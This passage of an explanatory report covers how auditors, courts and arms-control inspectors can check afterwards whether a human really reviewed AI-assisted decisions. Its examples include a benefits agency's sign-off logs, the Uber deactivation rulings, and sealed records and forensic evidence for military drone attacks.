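The lower end of the range is therefore 82.8% − 4.4 = 78.4%. The same calculation at the upper end gives 89.6%.

| Evidence | Range from the estimates | With 95% sampling uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 logged cases, assuming unlogged ones are the same | 90.0% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 200 logged cases, assuming nothing about unlogged ones | 73.8% to 91.8% | 69.7% to 94.6% |
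| 200 logged and 100 unlogged cases | 82.8% to 86.4% | 78.4% to 89.6% |

The auditor still can't say whether the agency kept its promise of 85%. Going by the estimates alone, the agency kept it only if at least 13 of the 20 undetermined reviews were adequate.

Examining more logged cases would now help, though it would have achieved little before the follow-up. The logged sample accounts for most of the remaining sampling uncertainty, and quadrupling it to 800 cases would roughly halve its contribution to the margin.

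These ranges do not account for the auditor's mistakes, such as judging a review adequate because the caseworker wrote a persuasive note. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, classifies such mistakes as nonsampling risk. They can occur even when an auditor examines every case.

### Counting unexaminable cases as failures

Financial auditors have a simpler rule for cases like the 20. Under AS 2315, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item, even by another method, should consider the reasons and "ordinarily" count the item as a deviation, meaning a failure to follow the prescribed control. Under the firmer British text, the auditor "shall treat" the item as a deviation. The British text gives lost documents as an example of why an item can't be examined. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, uses the same wording as the British text.

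If a decision needed a review and no evidence of one survives, the auditor also may not replace it with another decision. The FRC's standard allows a replacement when the test doesn't apply to the selected item, for example when an auditor looking for evidence of payment approval selects a properly cancelled cheque. The test does apply to a decision that needed a review.

Applied to the 100 unlogged cases, the rule gives 50 adequate reviews and 50 deviations, for a population share of 82.8%, the lower end of the range. Applied to all 1,800 unlogged decisions without any follow-up, it gives 73.8%, the lower worst-case bound. An auditor who follows the rule therefore reports the lower bound but not the upper one.

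That is prudent when the auditor is deciding whether to rely on a control, because the alternatives reward poor record-keeping. If the auditor left out the 20 undetermined cases, the unlogged share would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and the population share would be 85.05%. The agency would appear to have narrowly kept its promise because 20 files contain too little evidence to judge. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that they resemble the other 80, and an agency that knew this would have a reason to lose its worst files.

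The rule can mislead readers who take the result as a description of what happened. Of the 50 deviations, 30 are reviews the auditor found inadequate and 20 are reviews the auditor knows too little about to judge. Scaled up to the 1,800 unlogged decisions, these come to about 540 inadequate reviews and 360 unknown ones. A claim that caseworkers neglected 900 tenants would therefore be false or at least unproven. The standard itself, AS 2315, notes that a payment without evidence of the required approval may still have been properly authorised.

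The rule especially distorts comparisons between years and between offices. Suppose the agency repairs its logging and every decision next year has a sign-off. If caseworkers worked exactly as before, the true share of adequate reviews would still be around 82.8% to 86.4%, as the follow-up sample suggests, but the reported share would rise to that level from 73.8%. Managers might wrongly credit a training course with the improvement. An office that lost its archive in a flood would also look worse than one that kept its records but reviewed decisions carelessly.

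The auditor can keep the benefit of the rule and avoid these problems by reporting the 30 and the 20 separately and using the lower end of the range for decisions about reliance. Similarly, when auditors test amounts of money, AS 2315 doesn't require them to pursue unexamined items if counting them all as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion. If the agency had promised 80% instead of 85%, the estimate would pass even with all 20 counted as failures, although the sampling uncertainty would still reach below 80%. Because the agency promised 85%, the auditor has to look for more evidence. AS 2315 also tells auditors to consider what the missing documents imply about the risk of fraud and the integrity of managers.

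### How many cases are enough?

Auditors often hope to find no failures at all. To see what such a result would establish, suppose that 1% of reviews were inadequate. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If the auditor finds no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 1%, the 95% upper limit.

AS 2315 gives a smaller example. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be acceptably low. By the same calculation as before, if the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no deviations would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude under the standard that the risk is too high. Two out of 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, an auditor would find two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time,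 so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

When a sample is small, a few lost files can cause a failed test. In a sample of 60, two cases that nobody can examine are enough, even if all the other reviews were excellent.

The size of the population hardly matters once it is large. Three hundred clean cases would support almost the same limit for 8,200 logged decisions as for 8 million. But the limit would apply only to logged decisions. With 18% of decisions unlogged and nothing known about them, the failure rate for the whole population could still be as high as:

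0.82 × 1% + 18% = 18.8%

### When the failures belong to a few caseworkers

The sampling calculations assume that the auditor drew individual decisions at random from the whole log. Choosing a few caseworkers and examining a batch of files from each is often quicker, but results from the same caseworker are not independent, as with seeded errors. An auditor who finds three hundred clean files from one conscientious caseworker therefore learns almost nothing about that caseworker's colleagues.

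Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect. If the auditor examines m cases per caseworker, and c is the correlation between the results of two cases handled by the same person, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × c

Suppose the 200 logged cases came from 10 randomly chosen caseworkers, 20 cases each, and c is 0.1. The design effect is then 2.9, so the 200 cases contain about as much information as 69 independent ones. The 95% interval for the logged share widens from 85%–93% to about 81%–95%. Examining two cases from each of 100 caseworkers would avoid most of this loss, if the agency had that many. Dominitz and Manski report a design effect of 1.22 for the poll they studied, due to its design and weighting, and mention that polling organisations often ignore such effects.

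If decisions are drawn at random from the whole log, the ordinary interval is valid for that year's decisions, however much caseworkers differ. The auditor should still check which caseworkers did the inadequate reviews. If user 0417 did 15 of the 20 in the logged sample, an average of 90% adequate describes neither that caseworker nor the others. The FRC's standard suggests that when deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and test them all. It also warns that such deviations may be intentional. At the benefits agency, the auditor would examine all of user 0417's decisions, including the unlogged ones, and make a separate estimate for everyone else.

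## What can replace a missing sign-off, and what follows if nothing can?

The auditor who sampled 100 of the benefits agency's unlogged decisions could reach a verdict on 80 of them, because caseworkers leave traces outside the sign-off log when they study a file. They may open documents, correct a draft letter or phone the tenant. Nobody creates these traces to prove that a review took place, so they are harder to interpret than a sign-off, but people also have less reason to fake them.

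### Ranking the substitutes

An auditor can trust a trace more if the person under review had little influence over it and it was made close to the time of the decision. Caseworkers have a reason to describe their own work favourably, and even honest ones forget. American auditors follow a similar principle under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, which treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it.

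The table ranks eight substitutes on both criteria together, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | Who creates it, and when | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the applicant | Telephone company, during the call | Somebody at the agency rang the tenant before the decision | The call may have concerned something else or reached voicemail |
| File-access records | Software, during the work | An account opened a particular document at a particular time | The document may open automatically, or the caseworker may have used a paper copy |
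| Edits to an AI draft | Caseworker, before the letter goes out | Somebody changed the text, perhaps adding a fact the system lacked | Correcting spelling takes no review, and a good draft needs no edits |
| Messages | Caseworker and colleagues, often the same day | The caseworker knew of a problem before deciding | The agency may hand over only the helpful ones |
| Rosters | Managers, usually before the shift | Who could have reviewed the case | People swap shifts or do other work |
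| Appeal files | Other staff and the tenant, months later | What the file contained and whether the decision was wrong | The second reviewer's work can look like the first's |
| Interviews | Caseworker, months or years later | How the office worked and what an ambiguous trace means | People may describe their routine and believe they remember the case |
| Later attestations | Caseworker, for the audit | Somebody is willing to vouch for the review | A manager or lawyer may have written the text |

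The order is a rough guide because the two criteria can conflict. An appeal file comes partly from people with no stake in defending the first caseworker, but it is written late, whereas the caseworker's own messages are written promptly.

The ranking also depends on what the auditor is trying to establish. A roster is weak evidence that somebody reviewed a case, but it can be strong evidence that a particular person did not. If the roster and payroll both show that a caseworker was on leave in the week of the supposed review, the caseworker's later claim to have reviewed the file is probably false. Even a late statement can be useful if it contains a detail the auditor can check, such as a call that also appears on the telephone bill.

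Several traces from one system may be little better as evidence than a single trace. If a server failure destroyed a sign-off, it may also have destroyed that morning's access records. The auditor should then look for traces in other systems, and should not treat the missing access records as a sign that nobody opened the file.

### Reconstructing one unlogged decision

Case 3106 is one of the 1,800 decisions without a sign-off. On 4 June, the system recommended refusing housing support because the tenant's savings were above the limit, and it drafted a refusal letter. The auditor assembles this timeline from other systems:

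- 09:10: The AI system produces the recommendation and the draft.
- 09:31: Account 0423 opens the tenant's bank statements. Its next recorded action is seven minutes later.
- 09:40: According to the telephone bill, somebody at the office calls the tenant's number for six minutes.
- 09:52: Account 0423 adds a sentence to the draft, noting that the tenant still has both savings accounts.
- 14:00: The mailing system sends the refusal.

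After confirming that the systems' clocks agree, the auditor checks the conditions of adequate review. All the activity happened before the letter went out, while the agency could still change its decision. The caseworker who owns account 0423 was at work, had completed the training and held a written delegation. Someone using the same account rejected another recommendation at 11:15, so the caseworker could say no in practice. The bank statements had been in the file since May, and there were up to 21 minutes between opening them and editing the letter.

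The added sentence is the best evidence that somebody assessed the case. Neither the recommendation nor the draft mentioned whether the accounts were still open, so the information probably came from the call. The auditor rings the tenant, who remembers being asked about two accounts. A colleague could have used account 0423, but the only other people on duty had the same training and authority. The auditor therefore concludes that the review was adequate, but can't be certain who did it.

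If the agency had deleted the access records and the draft's edit history, and the tenant could not remember the call, the verdict would be "cannot be determined". The auditor would have only a roster and evidence of a six-minute call that might have been about a missing signature. If the letter had gone out at 09:11, the verdict would be "inadequate", however carefully somebody read the statements at 09:31, because the decision would already have taken effect.

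An auditor can call a review adequate only with evidence that every condition was met, and inadequate only with evidence that at least one was not. A lack of evidence supports neither verdict. It helps to write this rule down before opening any files, because otherwise an auditor who already suspects an office may interpret the same evidence differently from one who likes it.

### Deciding the case again

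When the traces run out, the auditor can still ask competent people to decide the case again. Auditors call this re-performance. It could work as follows:

1. Freeze the information. The auditor gives the assessors only the documents that were in the file at the time of the decision, and the rules then in force. If the tenant sent another bank statement the next day, it stays out.
2. Hide the outcome. The assessors don't learn what the agency decided, whether the tenant appealed or who won.
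3. Use two assessors who work separately and record their reasons before they talk to each other.
4. Measure how often they agree, and send the disagreements to a third person.

The auditor also has to decide whether to show the assessors the AI's recommendation. Assessors who see it may defer to it, as the original caseworker might have, so hiding it gives a better test of the decision. To find out whether a careful caseworker could have noticed an error on the original screen, the auditor should show the assessors that screen afterwards, as a separate exercise.

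Hiding the outcome reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. An assessor who knows that the tenant won an appeal over a one-off payment will look for that payment and think it was easy to spot, but the original caseworker had no such hint. Asking assessors to ignore the outcome works less well than withholding it. Assessors will also soon guess the outcome if the auditor sends them only refusals that tenants overturned, so the batch should include awards and unchallenged refusals too.

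Suppose two assessors re-decide 100 refusals:

| | B: supportable | B: not supportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supportable | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: not supportable | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 88 cases, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each called most refusals supportable would often agree by chance, here in 0.85 × 0.87 + 0.15 × 0.13 = 75.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

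κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the assessors' kappa of 0.50 shows only moderate agreement. Of the 20 refusals that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only 8. The rules may leave room for judgement in the other 12, in which case it would be unfair to call the original caseworker careless for choosing one of two defensible answers.

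### A supportable decision may still be unreviewed

Re-performance tests whether the file supported the decision, but the result is weak evidence of whether anyone reviewed the decision. Suppose the AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and caseworkers who review carefully catch half of its errors and never overturn a correct output. Then 97.5% of carefully reviewed decisions will be right, compared with 95% of unreviewed decisions.

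If the assessors find that a refusal was right, the likelihood ratio is 97.5 ÷ 95, or 1.03, which is almost no evidence of a careful review. An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance of a careful review should now think there is a 51% chance. If the refusal was wrong, the ratio is 2.5 ÷ 5, or 0.5, which is some evidence against a careful review and lowers the probability from 50% to 33%.

Re-performance still helps the tenant, who cares more about whether the refusal was right than about who looked at it. If the refusal was wrong, the agency can correct it.

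### Proof drills

Auditors usually reconstruct cases long after the event. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposed in The Regulatory Review that organisations practise beforehand with a "proof drill", a timed reconstruction of one recent case. A team from several departments assembles a file that an independent reviewer must be able to follow. Bouzoukas borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where exercises expose weaknesses that can be hard to see in written plans.

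The file needs four kinds of record:

- an audit trail, with times, of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- a description of the system in force, including its version, instructions, key settings and the approval of important changes
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes

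The 72-hour limit is only a starting point for some kinds of work, and Bouzoukas would adjust it to the risk. The team can redact sensitive data as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. The article gives the example of an invented firm that has an ethics statement and a governance chart but can't explain why it gave one safety complaint a low priority. The article doesn't report results from real drills.

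One failed drill shows that the organisation could not reconstruct at least one case in time. It may also reveal the cause, such as nobody on the team having permission to export the access records. A single success is weaker evidence, because if the benefits agency could reconstruct 82% of its decisions, it would still pass a drill on one randomly chosen case 82% of the time, and five in a row 37% of the time.

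A drill on a recent case also can't test whether records last. An agency that deletes its logs after six months could pass every drill on last week's cases and still fail an audit of last year's. An auditor could therefore ask for an older case as well. The auditor should also check when the software saved each record, in case the team wrote some of them during the 72 hours. Even a perfect file may contain only the responsible caseworker's name and a list of checks, which wouldn't show how carefully the caseworker did them.

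### Evidence in someone else's hands

An agency may fail a drill because another organisation has the records. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, software and human interventions, often under the control of different organisations. The organisation that must explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that affected the result.

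The auditor should therefore list who holds which records, and ask every holder to preserve them before requesting copies, because some suppliers will delete data on a schedule while lawyers are still discussing access. The agency can avoid most of this trouble by agreeing on retention periods, export formats and auditors' access when it signs the contract. A supplier's records can be more independent than the agency's own, but a supplier that fears blame for a faulty recommendation also has an interest in the outcome.

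Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a blog post for a training company, points out that a supplier's compliance documents are evidence about the tool. They can't establish whether anyone at the agency looked at the tool's output before acting on it.

Companies may also withhold information because it contains trade secrets. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2025 that an organisation cannot use trade secrets to refuse outright when someone asks how an automated decision about them was made. The organisation must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person receives. The ruling concerns the rights of people affected by decisions, so a private auditor will still usually need a contract that grants access.

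### What absence means in law

If no substitute turns up, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. In civil cases, a party that relies on a fact usually has to prove it. Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure contains this rule, with exceptions where a special rule or fairness requires a different division. Applied strictly, the rule would require tenants to prove that nobody reviewed their case, even though the events took place inside the agency, which holds the records.

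Courts can ease this by asking the claimant only for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if the defendant offers no answer. The defendant must then answer with specifics. When a data protection regulator investigates, the agency starts in a weaker position, because the GDPR requires the agency to be able to demonstrate its compliance.

A court may also draw an adverse inference, concluding that missing evidence would have harmed the party that failed to produce it. Courts are generally more willing to do this if the party controlled the evidence, had a duty to keep it and has no good explanation for its loss. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this inference for electronic records. The rule applies if a record that a party should have preserved for litigation is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep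 it, and the record cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to cure that harm. But it may presume that the record was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The presumption might therefore apply to an agency whose manager wiped the log after a tenant sued, but probably not to one that lost its log in a server failure.

These rules determine who loses when evidence is missing. If the agency has to prove that a review took place and can't, a court may treat the decision as unreviewed, even if a caseworker read every page. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022) describes an extreme example, a case that drivers brought against Uber in late 2020. Uber did not appear, so the court heard no evidence from it about human review, and in February 2021 the court ordered it to reinstate the drivers. Uber later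 said it had not known about the proceedings.

An auditor's report should distinguish between missing evidence of review and evidence that no review took place. If a thorough search finds nothing, the auditor can report that "the agency has not demonstrated that anyone reviewed this case", but reporting that "nobody reviewed this case" requires positive evidence, such as a letter sent one second after the recommendation.

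### What Uber could not prove

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments, two about Uber and one about Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one of the Uber cases, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision.

Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the team followed internal protocols, and two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021, the district court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions had involved meaningful human intervention.

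The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber's deactivation messages were also very general and mentioned no specific conduct (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to make the final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

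Uber said that it had interviewed the fourth driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court considered it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. The interview was much better evidence than the protocols, because it concerned this driver, took place before the decision and involved someone outside the company who could have denied it. It still didn't prove that the review was good, since an interviewer can listen to a driver and then simply follow the software's recommendation.

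The burden of proof mattered a great deal. Hiessl explains that the court could treat the absence of meaningful review as proven if the drivers made a prima facie case and Uber failed to rebut it under a stricter standard. The drivers knew that nobody had spoken to them, although they could not know what happened in Kraków.

Evidence of human work elsewhere in the process may not help either. Hiessl describes how the delivery company Glovo pointed out that people set its system's parameters and could correct the results. Italy's data protection authority rejected this argument. The corrections had affected only a small minority of riders. Proof of a reviewer's authority may also be insufficient. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the SCHUFA judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the responsible person had formal and substantive power to decide, provided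 the automated result was decisive.

### The right to an explanation, and later decisions

The Uber and Ola judgments also covered how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court ordered them to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and the weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. It rejected the companies' trade-secret defence because they could have disclosed part of the information.

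But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, so the fourth driver, who had lost on the main point, was also refused an explanation. This limit can deny people the information they need to find out whether a decision was automated. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported a similar complaint from drivers' organisations in 2021, that they had to prove automated decision-making before they could demand transparency. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

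Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023, the district court ordered it to pay EUR 584,000 in penalties, plus EUR 4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The court imposed the penalties because Uber withheld information, so they do not establish whether the teams had reviewed the decisions.

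The fine that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber in August 2026 rests on a stronger finding than the 2023 court ruling. The court found only that Uber had failed to show meaningful review. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, cites "the complete absence of human intervention". The findings don't conflict, because they concern different decisions. The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The drivers in the 2023 case had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber, whose appeal is pending, says people are involved in these decisions today, according to Hennis. Even if that is true, it is not evidence about decisions made between 2018 and 2022.

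## How could human control of military targeting be verified afterwards?

Human control is harder to verify after a military attack than at the benefits agency, where an auditor can ring the tenant, read the agency's letters and ask its software supplier for records. Witnesses to an attack may be dead, the weapon may have destroyed itself, and the armed force responsible usually keeps its records secret. Researchers have proposed two ways to check whether a person was in control. States could seal a record of every attack when it happens and disclose some of these records later, or outsiders could look for signs of automation in the attack itself and in the wreckage.

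Both proposals concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person who decides whether to attack. As with the tenant's refusal, a person's approval does not show that they assessed the target.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-profit, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them. Many governments use the phrase but have not agreed on a definition.

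In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. First, the system's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change. For example, if children climb onto a military truck, soldiers have a reason to spare it, and a system that meets this condition holds fire. Second, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who helps design or use it and who understands both its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

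On this account, pressing the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for having control. To test whether a system responds to human reasons, an investigator has to know what it would have done if the facts had been different, but the record of an attack contains only what it did. Tests with altered cases, similar to seeded errors, would be better evidence. A log can help trace an attack to a named person, but the investigator would need training records and interviews to find out whether that person understood the system.

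### The Pentagon's wording

The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to apply such judgement when they use force, so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive dates from 2012, and the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It permits weapons that select their own targets, so the human judgement may come well before the attack, when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

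The directive's main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, don't need this review, and neither do some systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a department official declined to comment on individual weapons.

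The directive probably has little effect on software that only recommends targets, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." A program that ranks possible targets on an analyst's screen, with no connection to a missile, would probably be excluded. If the department treated the program as part of a weapon system, the directive would apply, but the weapon would still be exempt from senior review as long as a person selected the targets.

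The department's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, call for appropriate judgement and care in the use of all its AI capabilities, which would include software that recommends targets. But neither these principles nor the directive's policy section requires a log of each human decision. The directive requires the technology in weapons to be auditable, but only by "relevant personnel", which would not normally include outsiders.

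### The UN talks

An international treaty could require such records, but no such treaty exists. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block one. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

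The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Even a binding treaty might not cover systems that only recommend targets, because the UN guidance's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them.

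### Sealing a record of each attack

Inspectors can't tell in advance whether a drone can attack by itself, because the same drone may work either under remote control or autonomously. Even if a state let them examine the software, it could install a different version after they left. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) therefore proposes that an international organisation check afterwards that a person controlled each attack. The proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons, apart from some defences against incoming missiles and shells, but allow remotely operated ones.

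Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated the scheme with some changes. Together, the two versions work as follows:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons. It installs "glass boxes", recording devices whose hardware and software designs are public, on the weapons and in their control stations.
2. The operator and the commander identify themselves, possibly with physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
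3. During an attack, a "black box" at the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The recording starts immediately before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack. The state keeps it.
4. The station's glass box stores a hash of the recording, which works as a digital seal, together with the time of the order.
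5. The weapon's glass box stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the station's code immediately after the attack, as evidence that the station and the weapon were in contact.
6. Inspectors collect the stored codes during visits or over a secure connection.
7. Months later, the organisation selects some attacks and asks the state for the recordings. It computes their hashes again, compares them with the stored codes, and examines what the operator saw and did.

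The delay is meant to make the scheme acceptable to armed forces, which would not let outsiders watch a battle live. Anyone who stole the organisation's database would learn nothing useful from the hashes. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, and considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann wanted the organisation to request recordings when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks. Suppose a state declares 2,000 attacks in a year, and 20 of them had no human control. If the organisation examines 100 at random, each of the 20 has a 5% chance of selection, so the chance of selecting at least one is about:

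1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Examining 300 attacks would raise this to 96%. But selecting an illegal attack only helps if the organisation can recognise it from the recording.

### Undeclared attacks and lost equipment

The glass box on the weapon can reveal some missing records. It detects firing independently, so if a registered drone fires without a command from its control station, inspectors will find a firing time with no matching code. Comparing the benefits agency's letters with its sign-offs is a similar check.

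An unregistered drone leaves no code, and a random check of declared attacks cannot select its attacks. The organisation would need a separate list of attacks, and Altmann suggests collecting witness statements and searching the internet. If villagers film an explosion at 14:05 and the organisation has no code from around that time, the state may have used an undeclared weapon. But a crewed aircraft or another country's forces may also have caused it.

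The state could also produce a recording of the wrong attack. The stored hash includes a time but not a place, so if the state carried out two attacks in the same minute, it could answer questions about one with the recording of the other, and the hash would still match. To detect this, investigators would have to compare the landscape in the video with the site of the explosion.

War also destroys records. If an enemy bombs the control station, the recording is lost even if the organisation still has the recording's hash. Many drones explode on their target, which destroys their glass boxes. For these drones, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station before impact and computing both hashes there. The drone's record would then be stored in the same place as the station's, so anyone who could tamper with the station could tamper with both records.

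A state could also falsely claim to have lost an embarrassing recording. If recordings were missing for 300 of its 2,000 attacks and the other 1,700 all passed inspection, the share of attacks under human control could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to devise rules for self-destroying weapons and study how states might cheat.

### Staged and unthinking operators

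A state could also stage human control. Suppose a drone's computer chooses a target and waits ten seconds for a soldier to press "engage", but attacks anyway if the soldier does nothing. When the soldier presses the button in time, the video will show the soldier's hands on the controls, and the order will come before the firing. Investigators could expose the deception only by finding an attack in which nobody pressed the button, or by examining the drone's software, which states are unlikely to allow.

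Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the command, and claim only that the evidence could be made difficult to forge. A state could still feed false video into the system during the attack, before the glass box computes the hash. It would have to do this for every illegal attack, because it could not know which attacks the organisation would select.

In other cases, the operator can stop the attack but approves it without thinking. The scheme would record more about such an approval than most civil audit logs do, because investigators could see the operator's screen and measure the time before the order. Investigators could conclude that the review was inadequate if the operator had only four seconds and a blurred image, but they could not tell whether an operator with two minutes and a clear image had assessed the image.

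Gubrud and Altmann would deal with this partly through rules for operators and commanders. An operator might have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to start the attack, though the second click could be as thoughtless as the first. Commanders would face a demanding rule that required them to hold fire, even if an AI system recommended an attack, unless they had enough other information to distinguish fighters from civilians.

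The recording could miss an AI recommendation because it starts immediately before the operator selects the target. An analyst may have accepted the recommendation days earlier, in another building, and added the target to a list. Investigators would then see the operator carry out an order, but not how the analyst had chosen the target. To cover decision-support systems, the scheme would have to seal those earlier records too.

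### Inferring autonomy without the state's logs

The glass-box scheme works only if states agree to it. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes evidence that outsiders could collect without the attacking state's help.

Reaction speed is one sign of whether a person controlled an attack. If a drone responds to an unexpected event much faster than a person could, a person probably didn't direct the response. Sensors near the battlefield might measure this speed. But a person may have chosen the target beforehand, since some drones use machine vision to steer the last part of an attack on a target that an operator has selected. A slow reaction is even weaker evidence of human control, because a programmer can add a delay to an autonomous weapon.

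The number of drones in an attack can also be evidence about human control, because people are unlikely to control hundreds of drones individually. Investigators could compare the number of separate manoeuvres with the number of available operators, much as an auditor compares decisions with working hours. Kallenborn points out that drones following preprogrammed GPS routes could produce a similar effect, and arms controllers have not been particularly worried about that kind of autonomy. Drones that adapt together to unexpected events are better evidence that people were not in control.

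Investigators can also examine drones that crash or get shot down, which may contain flight logs, images and video. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously, although investigators would first have to rule out that an operator controlled it through a fibre-optic cable that was later lost. An AI chip does not prove autonomy, because the drone may use it only for navigation or to help an operator.

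Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. This seems too confident, since a crude autonomous weapon might work with an ordinary processor. Kallenborn mentions in the same article that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns and that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills.

Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often have no reference copy of their software. A recovered drone may show what it could do but not which mode it was using. This was part of the dispute about the Turkish-made Kargu-2, after a 2021 UN report alleged that one had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

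The inspectors may not be neutral either, because the side that recovers a drone is often the one it attacked. Kallenborn therefore suggests combining the forensic results with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and the state's military policies.

Altmann's scheme could use some of the same signs to decide which recordings to request. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast, and swarms that split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. The organisation could then check its suspicion against the sealed record. Using the signs and the record together would be more reliable than using either alone.

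### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths.

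The school was less than 100 yards from a naval site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International indicate that the building was inside the site's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

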